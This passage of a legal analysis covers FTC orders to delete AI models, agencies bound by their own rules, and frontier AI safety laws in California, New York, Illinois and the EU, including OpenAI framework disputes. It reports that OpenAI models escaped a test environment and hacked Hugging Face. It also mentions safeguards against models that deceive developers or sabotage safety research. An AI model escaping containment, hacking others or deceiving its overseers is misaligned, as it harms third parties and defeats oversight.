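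Disgorgement would suit the manufacturer that started selling nine days early, because a court could order it to surrender its profit from those days. The CJEU similarly made recipients in the state aid cases pay interest for the time they held the money too soon. But disgorgement also requires that the defendant violated someone's legally protected interests. Business groups asked the Supreme Court to consider breaches that violate no investor's interests, and a report filed late might be one. The Court did not address this question because Sripetch had not disputed the point. It also did not decide whether the SEC may keep money that it can't feasibly return to investors. Justice Thomas would require a jury trial for disgorgement in future. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues call the ruling "notably narrow" in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement, But Leaves Questions*.

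### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has devised a remedy against companies that build software from improperly obtained data. It orders the company to delete the data and any model or algorithm developed with it.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photograph storage app, turned on face recognition by default and deceived people who closed their accounts about what would happen to their photographs. Everalbum had used some customers' photographs to develop face recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, and models and algorithms it had developed with users' biometric data.

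In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a government case over a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the company had collected children's personal information without properly notifying their parents or getting the parents' consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy the algorithms it had derived from that information.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was broader, because its main complaint was careless use of face recognition rather than deception in collecting the data. The FTC said that the system falsely identified customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test its accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards. Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had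 collected and the models derived from them.

The FTC brought the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases under its general law against unfair and deceptive practices, and the WW case under a law on children's privacy. Neither law mentions deleting models. The FTC's best argument is that courts have long given it wide discretion to design orders, as long as they are reasonably related to the violation. But no judge tested that argument in these cases, because all three companies settled. A company that settles gives up its objections, and a court may approve a settlement that goes further than what it could have ordered after a trial. The FTC imposed a similar order on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, but that company was bankrupt and did not defend itself.

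In a contested case, a court would first have to decide whether deletion stops a violation or takes away the gains from it. In 1974, one appeals court held in *Heater v. FTC* that the FTC's power to order a business to "cease and desist" did not include making it refund customers for past conduct. But in 1977, another largely upheld an FTC order that made the manufacturer of Listerine correct its old advertisements. The company had claimed for decades that the mouthwash helped to prevent colds, and the judges reasoned that people would go on believing this unless the company told them otherwise.

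Model deletion resembles the Listerine order if the company keeps using a model that recognises faces because it learned from photographs obtained by deception. It resembles the refund if the aim is to deny the company a valuable asset. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data. His reasoning supports disgorgement, but it does little to help the FTC defend deletion as an injunction after *AMG*.

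The court would also have to consider how much of the model came from the breach. The FTC's orders cover models that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the data. If one photograph in a thousand came from deceived customers, deleting the whole model seems far out of proportion. The Kentucky court gave the neighbour a third of the profits and did not close the cave. A model is harder to divide, because removing a photograph from the training data doesn't remove what the model already learned from it. A company could retrain the model without the deceived customers' data, but retraining a large model may be very expensive.

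The FTC would therefore need to explain why it chose deletion over something milder. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), a boycott had disrupted deliveries, and the agency responded by allowing a new trucking company to serve the area. The Supreme Court set aside the order because the agency had made no findings to justify choosing it over other remedies the law offered. If deletion cost a company much more than it had gained, the company could also argue that the order was really a penalty, which the FTC usually can't impose for a first deceptive or unfair practice.

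### Should agencies devise their own remedies?

Supporters argue that legislators cannot list every remedy in advance. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it could not have specified what to do about a face recognition model. After *AMG*, the agency often can't recover money quickly, so without deletion a company might build a profitable product by deceiving people, promise not to do it again and keep the product. Deletion is also easier to check than a vague duty to behave better. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

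Opponents reply that the choice of sanctions belongs to the legislature, the principle behind both *AMG* and the European judgment about late rapeseed oil. Settlements make the problem worse, because a small company that can't afford to fight may accept an order it could have defeated, and the agency then presents that order to the next company as normal practice.

Later commissioners can set aside an order that earlier ones obtained by settlement. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes one such order, against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Rytr had agreed to stop offering a service that generated customer reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set the Rytr order aside,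 concluding that its own complaint had not described a violation of the law. The FTC still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products, which could include false promises about safety.

A court that refuses to imply a remedy can't count on the legislature to supply one. Congress sometimes corrects a court that reads an agency's powers narrowly, as it did within months of *Liu*. But after *AMG*, the House passed a bill in 2021 to restore the FTC's power to recover money, and the Senate never voted on it.

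Agencies should probably be free to devise orders that end a violation or repair its continuing effects, as long as they give reasons and a court can review the orders. They should have clearer authority before they take profits or punish a company, because those remedies are harder to derive from a power to make someone stop. Under this approach, the FTC could justify ordering a company to delete a model built mainly from deceived customers' photographs, but it would struggle if those photographs were a tiny part of the training data. The FTC would benefit from defending one strong deletion order in court against a company that contests it, because a favourable judgment would remain a precedent even if later commissioners cancelled the order.

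## Rules and promises that public bodies make for themselves

Suppose no statute requires an agency to wait 30 days before approving a product, but the agency adopts that rule itself, in a regulation or a published policy, and then approves a product on day 21. The agency never had to make the rule and could repeal it, but courts in the United States and England will often hold the agency to it while it remains in force. This is the area of public law closest to a company's safety pledge.

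### The Accardi principle

Joseph Accardi was born in Italy and entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that the government could deport him, but he asked the Attorney General to suspend the deportation, which a statute allowed for some people of good moral character. The Attorney General had delegated this power by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals and told the Board to use its own discretion. The Board refused Accardi's request in 1953. He claimed that the Attorney General had already sent its members a confidential list of 100 "unsavory characters" to be deported, with Accardi's name on it.

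In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Accardi was entitled to try to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision not to suspend his deportation. A regulation with the force of law left that decision to the Board's own judgment, and the Attorney General could not bypass the Board or dictate its decision while the regulation remained in force. Under what lawyers call the Accardi principle, an agency must follow its own binding regulations until it changes them.

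Justice Jackson, dissenting, compared suspending a deportation to granting a pardon, which nobody can claim as a right. The Board was also part of the Attorney General's own office, and the Attorney General could overrule it at any time. Accardi had no right to stay in the country, as Jackson said, but the majority held only that he had a right to a decision by the Board itself. It did not review how the Board had used its discretion.

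Accardi would get a new hearing before the Board if he proved his claim, but he failed to prove it. The trial judge heard from the Board's members and a former Attorney General, and found that nobody had told the Board what to decide. Justice Clark (1955), in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi*, accepted that finding for the majority and noted that there had been no list as such. Justice Black objected that the former Attorney General had admitted classing Accardi as a racketeer long before the Board ruled. In Black's view, members whom the Attorney General could remove at will would find it hard to ignore his opinion of Accardi.

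William Vitarelli, an employee of the Interior Department, won a stronger remedy under the principle in 1959. The department could have dismissed him without giving a reason, but it dismissed him on security grounds and didn't follow its own procedure for such cases. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to reinstatement, although the department could lawfully dismiss him again afterwards. In 2025 Judge Reyes treated the possibility of a second, lawful dismissal as a reason not to reinstate the inspectors general.

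### Rules made for the agency's convenience

The principle doesn't cover every rule an agency writes. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated road haulage, could give a carrier temporary permission to operate if a customer urgently needed a service that no existing carrier could supply. Its rules required the customer to submit at least 11 items of information, including the names of carriers that had failed or refused to help. American Farm Lines wanted to carry freight for the Defense Department. The department's statement did not list all those carriers or give the dates it had approached them, but the Commission granted permission.

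In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), rival carriers argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had to enforce its own rules. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority disagreed, holding that the rules at issue existed mainly to help the Commission collect information. An agency may relax such a rule, and a court will step in only if the person complaining shows substantial prejudice. The rivals would have struggled to show that, since they had filed 156 pages of objections.

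Three justices dissented. Justice Brennan argued that the missing details served a national policy of regulating competition between carriers and did more than help the Commission with its paperwork. His objection points to a weakness in the majority's test, because a rule that gathers information for an agency often protects somebody as well. The agency in the invented example could probably shorten its 30-day wait for a good reason if it adopted the wait so that staff could check the file, but probably not if it did so to let the public respond. Once it has broken the rule, the agency will naturally prefer to say that the wait was for its staff.

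*United States v. Caceres* (1979) concerned a rule that did protect people outside the agency. Caceres had offered a tax agent money to settle an audit in his favour. The agent wore a hidden transmitter to two meetings in early 1975. The Internal Revenue Service's manual required agents to get the Justice Department's approval for such recordings unless there were less than 48 hours in which to ask. Officials treated both meetings as emergencies, but the lower courts found that the agency's own scheduling had caused the rush. The Justice Department's approval came five days after the second meeting.

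The U.S. Supreme Court let the jury hear the recordings. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required the agency to have this rule, Caceres had not relied on it, and the Justice Department would clearly have approved the request if it had arrived sooner. The Court distinguished his case from a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside an agency's decision, where the agency's breach of its own rules may well be a ground for relief. The decision therefore limits the exclusionary rule more than it limits the Accardi principle.

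The majority also worried that if strict enforcement lost the government convictions, agencies that were free to have no rules might write fewer or vaguer ones. The Court thought it better to have a good manual and tolerate an occasional mistake. It made a similar prediction about land use plans 25 years later in the Utah wilderness case.

This is a serious argument against enforcing any voluntary standard, but it leaves out why bodies adopt such standards. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Caceres*, Justice Marshall noted that the head of the tax agency had assured a congressional subcommittee that detailed regulations would keep eavesdropping under control. An agency that has reassured its critics this way can't drop the rules without attracting the scrutiny it wanted to avoid. It also has a weaker claim to leniency when it breaks them.

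### Immigration arrests in 2025 and 2026

The Accardi principle came from immigration law and has recently become relevant there again. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can release someone who has a deportation order and place them under an order of supervision, which sets conditions such as regular check-ins. Federal regulations limit ICE's power to revoke that release, and require it to tell the person why and promptly hold an informal interview. RFK Human Rights' *Challenging Revocation of Orders of Supervision through Habeas Corpus* (2025), a guide for lawyers with a template brief, reports that in February 2025 a leaked ICE memorandum encouraged officers to detain such people again. The memorandum also repeated the duties to give reasons and hold an interview.

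In September 2025, Helen Funes, a Honduran woman with a deportation order from 2004, went to a check-in in Manhattan with her two-year-old son. She had met all the conditions of her release, but an officer told her that she would be detained. When her lawyer asked why, the officer said that there was a new president and that anyone with a final order was being taken into custody. That evening, after her lawyer had gone, the officer came to her cell and gave her a written notice with a different reason, which was that ICE could now deport her quickly. The notice misdated her deportation order by 20 years, and ICE could not show that the official who signed it had authority to revoke her release. She never had an interview. The next morning ICE moved her to Louisiana.

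ICE asked the court to let it hold the interview now and keep her in custody meanwhile. Judge Engelmayer (2025), in *Funes Gamez v. Francis*, ordered her immediate release instead. He relied on the constitutional right to due process and on *Morton v. Ruiz*, a 1974 decision that agencies must follow their own procedures where people's rights are affected. He accepted that breaking a regulation doesn't always violate due process, but found that this one supplied the bare minimum of notice and a chance to respond. An immigration judge had granted her husband and daughter asylum, so she had real arguments to make, and nobody could know whether they would have persuaded ICE. Judge Engelmayer refused to restrict ICE's future actions toward her.

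In *Kaw B. H. v. Noem* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited *Accardi* directly. Kaw H., a refugee from Myanmar, had served a prison sentence for assault and attempted robbery. The government couldn't deport him to Myanmar because an immigration judge had found that he would probably be tortured there. ICE released him under supervision in December 2025. Seven weeks later, agents arrested him at home, less than two hours after he returned from a routine appointment, and gave his lawyers no explanation.

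The regulations allowed ICE to detain him again only if he had broken a condition of his release or if changed circumstances made his deportation significantly likely in the near future. The government offered one sentence about working on his removal to some other country. Judge Brasel found no evidence that anything had changed in those seven weeks, and ICE had not sent him the required notice. She held that either failure justified release on its own and ordered ICE to free him within 24 hours on his earlier conditions.

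Both people got more than the new hearing that the Supreme Court offered Accardi. They had asked for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful custody, whose traditional remedy is release. ICE could arrest them again if it had proper grounds and followed the rules. But release changes the agency's incentives, because it can no longer hold someone first and supply the reasons later.

### Promises and published policies in England

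English courts also enforce promises that never became regulations, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. A road accident in 1971 left Pamela Coughlan paralysed. In 1993 her health authority persuaded her and several other patients to move from a hospital to a new home, Mardon House, by promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close the home because of the cost.

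In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that breaking this promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. The judges decided for themselves whether the public interest was strong enough to justify the breach, rather than asking only whether the authority had acted rationally. The promise was clear, it concerned the homes of a few very vulnerable people, and keeping it would only cost money. The court upheld an order quashing the decision to close the home. The authority could have tried again with a stronger reason or a comparable place for her to live.

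Few claimants manage to enforce a public body's promise about what it will decide. The promise must be clear and unqualified, and judges are much more reluctant to stop a government from changing a general policy than to protect a few people who received a personal assurance. A promise to consult is easier to enforce because it leaves the final decision open. In 2003 the British government promised the fullest public consultation before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace sued when ministers backed new stations after an inadequate consultation, and in 2007 the High Court declared the process unfair and the decision unlawful. The government consulted again and backed nuclear power in 2008.

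An English public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, even if it has made no promise to anyone in particular. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Office had published a policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners after their sentences while they awaited deportation. From 2006 to 2008 it secretly applied a different policy, under which it detained almost all of them. The Supreme Court held that the Home Office had therefore falsely imprisoned two men. But it awarded them only £1 each, because the Home Office could and would have detained them lawfully under the published policy.

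In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), an Indian student applied to stay longer in Britain. He had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days in a row, but his bank statements covered only 22. The Home Office had instructed its caseworkers to ask for a missing statement in such cases. They refused his application without asking, and the Supreme Court quashed the refusal.

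Mandalia hadn't known about the instructions when he applied, so it would have been artificial to say he expected officials to follow them. The court held that he didn't need to have expected this, because people are entitled to have officials decide their cases under the policy that applies to everyone else. Caceres lost partly because he had not relied on the tax agency's manual, but he was trying to keep evidence of bribery from a jury, whereas Mandalia only wanted officials to consider his application properly.

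An English court would probably quash the approval given on day 21 if the agency had published a 30-day policy and could not give a good reason for departing from it. An American court would first ask whether the agency had meant its policy to be binding, and many policy statements fail that test.

### Constitutional conventions

Constitutional conventions are rules that politicians regard as binding although no court will enforce them. Like an agency's policies, they come from the people they bind. In 1980 Pierre Trudeau's government in Canada decided to ask the British Parliament, which still controlled much of Canada's constitution, to add a charter of rights and a procedure for future amendments. Only two of the ten provinces supported the plan.

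In the Patriation Reference of September 1981, seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that no law required the provinces' consent, but six held that a convention required a "substantial degree" of it. Those six looked for precedents, for evidence that politicians had felt bound by them, and for a reason behind the rule, which they found in Canada's federal system. The court declared that the convention existed but made no order to enforce it, and the government could lawfully have gone ahead without that consent.

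Trudeau went back to the provinces instead. In November, nine of them accepted a revised plan, which let legislatures override some of the charter's rights for five years at a time. The British Parliament passed it in 1982.

The declaration therefore achieved a good deal, partly because Trudeau needed the British Parliament to act. A committee of its members had already advised that Parliament need not do so without enough provincial support, and a ruling that his plan was unconstitutional in the political sense gave Parliament a reason to refuse. A declaration is likely to do much less against a government that can act alone. This one also did not protect Quebec, which rejected the deal. In 1982 the court held that no convention gave that province a veto. The vague phrase "substantial degree" had allowed a compromise that left Quebec out.

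In *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the UK Supreme Court refused to grant even a declaration. By convention, the British Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved Scottish matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. A 2016 statute said that this "is recognised". Scotland's senior law officer argued that the convention applied to a law starting Britain's exit from the European Union. The judges unanimously held that the statute had only recorded a political convention, and that courts could not rule on its scope or operation. The next year, the British Parliament passed a major law on leaving the EU after the Scottish Parliament had refused consent.

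The Canadian approach seems more useful where the facts are clear and someone other than the court can act on the ruling. Its critics reasonably fear that a court that rules on duties it can't enforce will look partisan, or weak if politicians ignore it. The British case also shows why drafting matters, since a commitment written into a statute isn't necessarily a legal duty.

### Do these doctrines reach private firms?

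Courts hold public bodies to their own rules because of the kind of power those bodies have. In Accardi, the Attorney General's regulation bound him because he had used legal authority to make it. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, English judges call a broken promise an abuse of power because officials hold their powers for the public and should treat people consistently. A company spends its own money and may generally change its mind unless a contract, statute or other legal rule prevents it. As the law stands, neither doctrine applies when a developer breaks its own frontier AI framework, the document it publishes on limiting catastrophic risks.

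English law extends public duties to some private bodies. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review a panel that the City of London had set up to police takeovers. The panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it supervised. But it performed a public function, and the government relied on it instead of regulating takeovers directly. In 1992 the same court refused to review the Jockey Club, which ran British horse racing, because its power over racehorse owners came from their agreement to its rules.

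An AI developer could be said to resemble the takeover panel if a government held back from legislating because companies had promised to regulate themselves. The comparison is weak for a single company because its framework controls only its own conduct, while the panel controlled other people's. It would be stronger for an industry body that tested its members' models and could stop a release, particularly if ministers relied on its decisions.

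Some American courts hold private institutions to their own procedures without relying on the idea that they exercise public power. In *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980), New York's highest court held that a private college had to give a suspended student the hearing and review that its published guidelines promised. The reasoning is close to that in *Accardi*, and here too the institution could have chosen not to write the rules. But the student had enrolled and stood to lose her place. Someone who has no dealings with an AI developer, and only shares the risk that its models will cause a disaster, has no comparable relationship on which to base a claim.

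## AI safety statutes: fines without invalidation

Courts don't hold a private company to its own safety framework merely because it published one. A California statute has held the largest AI developers to theirs since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. All three set a fine for a developer that breaks its framework, so courts don't need to imply one. But none of them creates a power to cancel a model's release, and each also contains duties with no stated consequence. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines and lets officials have a model taken off the market.

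### The framework duty in California

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

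The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, when it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident counts only if the model contributed to it in one of a few listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

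SB 53 leaves the choice of danger thresholds and safeguards to the developer, which must then follow the ones it chooses, much as the Accardi principle requires an agency to follow its own rules. The developer can change its thresholds and safeguards without permission, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of four breaches:

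- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that SB 53 forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### Duties outside the penalty clause

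SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers, but some of its duties bind everyone who trains a frontier model. A smaller developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute names no penalty for breaching these duties.

Because the threshold depends on revenue, a developer that falls below it may still be large in other ways. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. If it then lost control of the model and someone was injured, it would have a duty to tell the state but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

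Legislators probably meant to leave this gap. In their findings they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a court that added a fine would reverse that choice. For these companies the duty resembles the Roman *lex imperfecta*, a norm without a sanction. The attorney general might still find a remedy elsewhere, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice under California's unfair competition law, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. A smaller developer would reply that the legislature had deliberately spared it.

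Large developers also have duties that the penalty clause does not mention. They must review their frameworks every year and, if they black out part of a published document, keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could argue that a company that skips the review has broken its own framework, since the framework has to explain how the company will revisit it. The five-year rule is harder to fit under any of the four listed breaches, yet without the full version the state may be unable to prove what the company concealed.

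Even a duty with a penalty can fail to cover the events people worry about. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm, such as death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI later asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for such incidents, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

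### No power to stop a release

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the developer releases the model without the report, the state can seek a fine, but the statute does not take the model off the market.

California does not require approval to release a model, so a court has no official act to void. To stop a release, a judge would have to grant an injunction.

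SB 53 provides for injunctions in its rules on whistleblowers but not in its rules on frameworks. An employee responsible for managing safety risks can ask a court to stop the developer from punishing her for reporting a danger, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up. The framework rules provide only for fines, so a judge would probably infer that legislators didn't want SB 53 itself used to halt a release.

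The best argument against that inference is a clause in SB 53 that requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the legislature described its aim as creating "more transparency", which would support an order to publish a missing report better than an order to withdraw a model. The attorney general can also use other laws. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack alleged a public nuisance and unfair business practices. The article mentions no claim under SB 53.

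Whether private claimants can sue is slightly less clear. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that California lets only its attorney general sue for the penalty but, unlike New York and Illinois, has no clause expressly denying a private right of action. A member of the public could argue that this omission permits private suits for other remedies. The argument is weak, because legislators who let only the attorney general seek the penalty are unlikely to have wanted everyone else to enforce the same duties.

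### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with text that closely follows California's, often word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

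Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Its penalties match New York's, but the duty to adopt and follow a framework begins only in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, as another California State Assembly analysis shows, but the enacted law does not.

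| Duty | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer follows its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York, from 2028 |
| Smaller developer publishes a basic report | No penalty named | No penalty named | No penalty named |
| Large developer has a yearly audit | No such duty | No such duty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, from 2028 |
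| Large developer files a disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day, from 2027 |
| Large developer gives staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Employees may sue | No such duty | Not in the Act's penalty clause |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material departures. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send a copy to the state.

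The developer can be fined for having no audit, but it has no separate duty to act on the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general could still sue over any breach the auditor found. The audit may therefore be most useful as evidence, since outsiders otherwise have to work out from a company's publications whether it followed its own rules.

Illinois also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report dangers. The Act's penalty clause does not include these duties, and the Act expressly creates no private right of action. An employee who suffers retaliation may still be able to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, but that law may not help an employee whose only complaint is that the company has no anonymous reporting system.

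New York and Illinois both use the negative wording that courts in older cases treated as a sign of invalidity. In both states, "[n]o large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is almost a licence requirement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and doesn't have to show that any model is safe. The stated penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus whatever the company owes.

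Neither state expressly empowers the office that receives these statements to shut down a model. An attorney general could argue that a ban on operating without a statement implies that a court can stop the operation, and that argument is stronger than any available under California's framework duty. But a judge would probably just order the company to file the statement, which takes much less time than training a model.

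### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, led to the first prominent dispute over SB 53. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card described the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the classification triggered safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. The safeguards were meant to deal with a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. If OpenAI's framework required them before release, the company had broken its own rules and therefore SB 53.

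OpenAI called this a misreading, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It admitted its wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

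Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding or penalty appears to have followed. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

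Judges normally want a rule to be clear before they punish someone for breaking it, as the Court of Justice did when it annulled the deduction for late rapeseed oil. That principle protects people from vague rules written by the state, but in the February dispute OpenAI wrote the rule itself and knew better than anyone what it was supposed to mean. A developer shouldn't be able to reduce its legal risk by drafting badly, so a court should give little weight to OpenAI's preferred reading unless the framework's text or the company's earlier practice supports it.

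If the later explanation materially changed the framework, rather than only clarifying it, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification within 30 days. The statute excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. Good faith should therefore help OpenAI more against an accusation of misleading the public than against the accusation that it skipped a safeguard.

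The Midas Project made a second allegation in September that may be easier to test. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company committed to assess each new model for four risks, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

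OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. It had published evaluations under that older framework, but the Midas Project says they don't cover loss of control. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, the attorney general could ask whether its public reports adequately summarised the results. If it never assigned them, the attorney general could ask whether it broke the framework. OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations under SB 53.

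Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less, a response the US Supreme Court feared from agencies in *Caceres*. SB 53 offers limited protection against this, because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not how demanding the framework must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

### Fines and recalls under the EU AI Act

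The EU sets some of the rules itself. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the article numbers and lists below are from the 2024 text.

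Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or for refusing to hand over information, give the Commission access to a model or carry out a measure that the Commission has requested.

Under Article 93, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The American state laws contain no such power. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine under Article 101. This differs from invalidity because a late document does not automatically make the model's release unlawful from the start. The Commission has to decide that it is worth acting, and its measure governs what the provider does next.

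National authorities enforce most of the other duties. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher, for breaches of listed duties. The list covers:

- the main duties of companies that provide, import, distribute or use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants
- the duties of authorised representatives and of the bodies that certify such systems
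- the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at certain artificial content

Two well-known duties are missing from the 2024 list. Article 4 required providers and users of AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Article 27 required public bodies and some private firms to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them, and to report the results to the national authority.

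Breaching a duty that is missing from the list can still have consequences. Article 99(1) requires each EU country to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for infringements of the Act, and allows warnings and other measures besides fines. One country could therefore fine a hospital for skipping the rights assessment while another only warned it. If a country's law contained no penalty for that breach, its authorities would struggle to justify a fine under the Act alone.

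A person affected by the hospital's system might instead ask a court to annul a decision that relied on it. In the case of the asylum applicant UZ, the Court of Justice held that missing records did not make data use unlawful. But Article 27 requires the assessment before the first use, so a claimant could argue that the hospital may not use the system until it has completed the assessment.

Article 83 is more explicit about some paperwork faults. If a high-risk system lacks its conformity marking or registration, the national authority must first tell the provider to correct the fault. If the provider does not, the authority must take proportionate steps to restrict the system or remove it from the market. This order is sensible for a procedural breach because a company can fix an innocent mistake cheaply but can't ignore the duty indefinitely.

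### When a US agency must switch a system off

The US federal government has adopted an even more direct consequence for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight, among other safeguards. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

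This express consequence fits the breach well because it removes the risk that the safeguards were meant to control and lets the agency resume once it has done the work. Its weakness is that the agency itself decides which systems are high-impact and whether they comply, and its own official grants the waivers.

Someone harmed by a system that an agency should have switched off would struggle to enforce the memorandum directly, because it is an internal executive-branch instruction, not a regulation. They might do better to challenge the decision the agency made with the system's help.

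### The fines for a $20 billion company

Under Article 101, the Commission could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual worldwide revenue up to 3 per cent of that revenue, or $600 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of the same developer's revenue.

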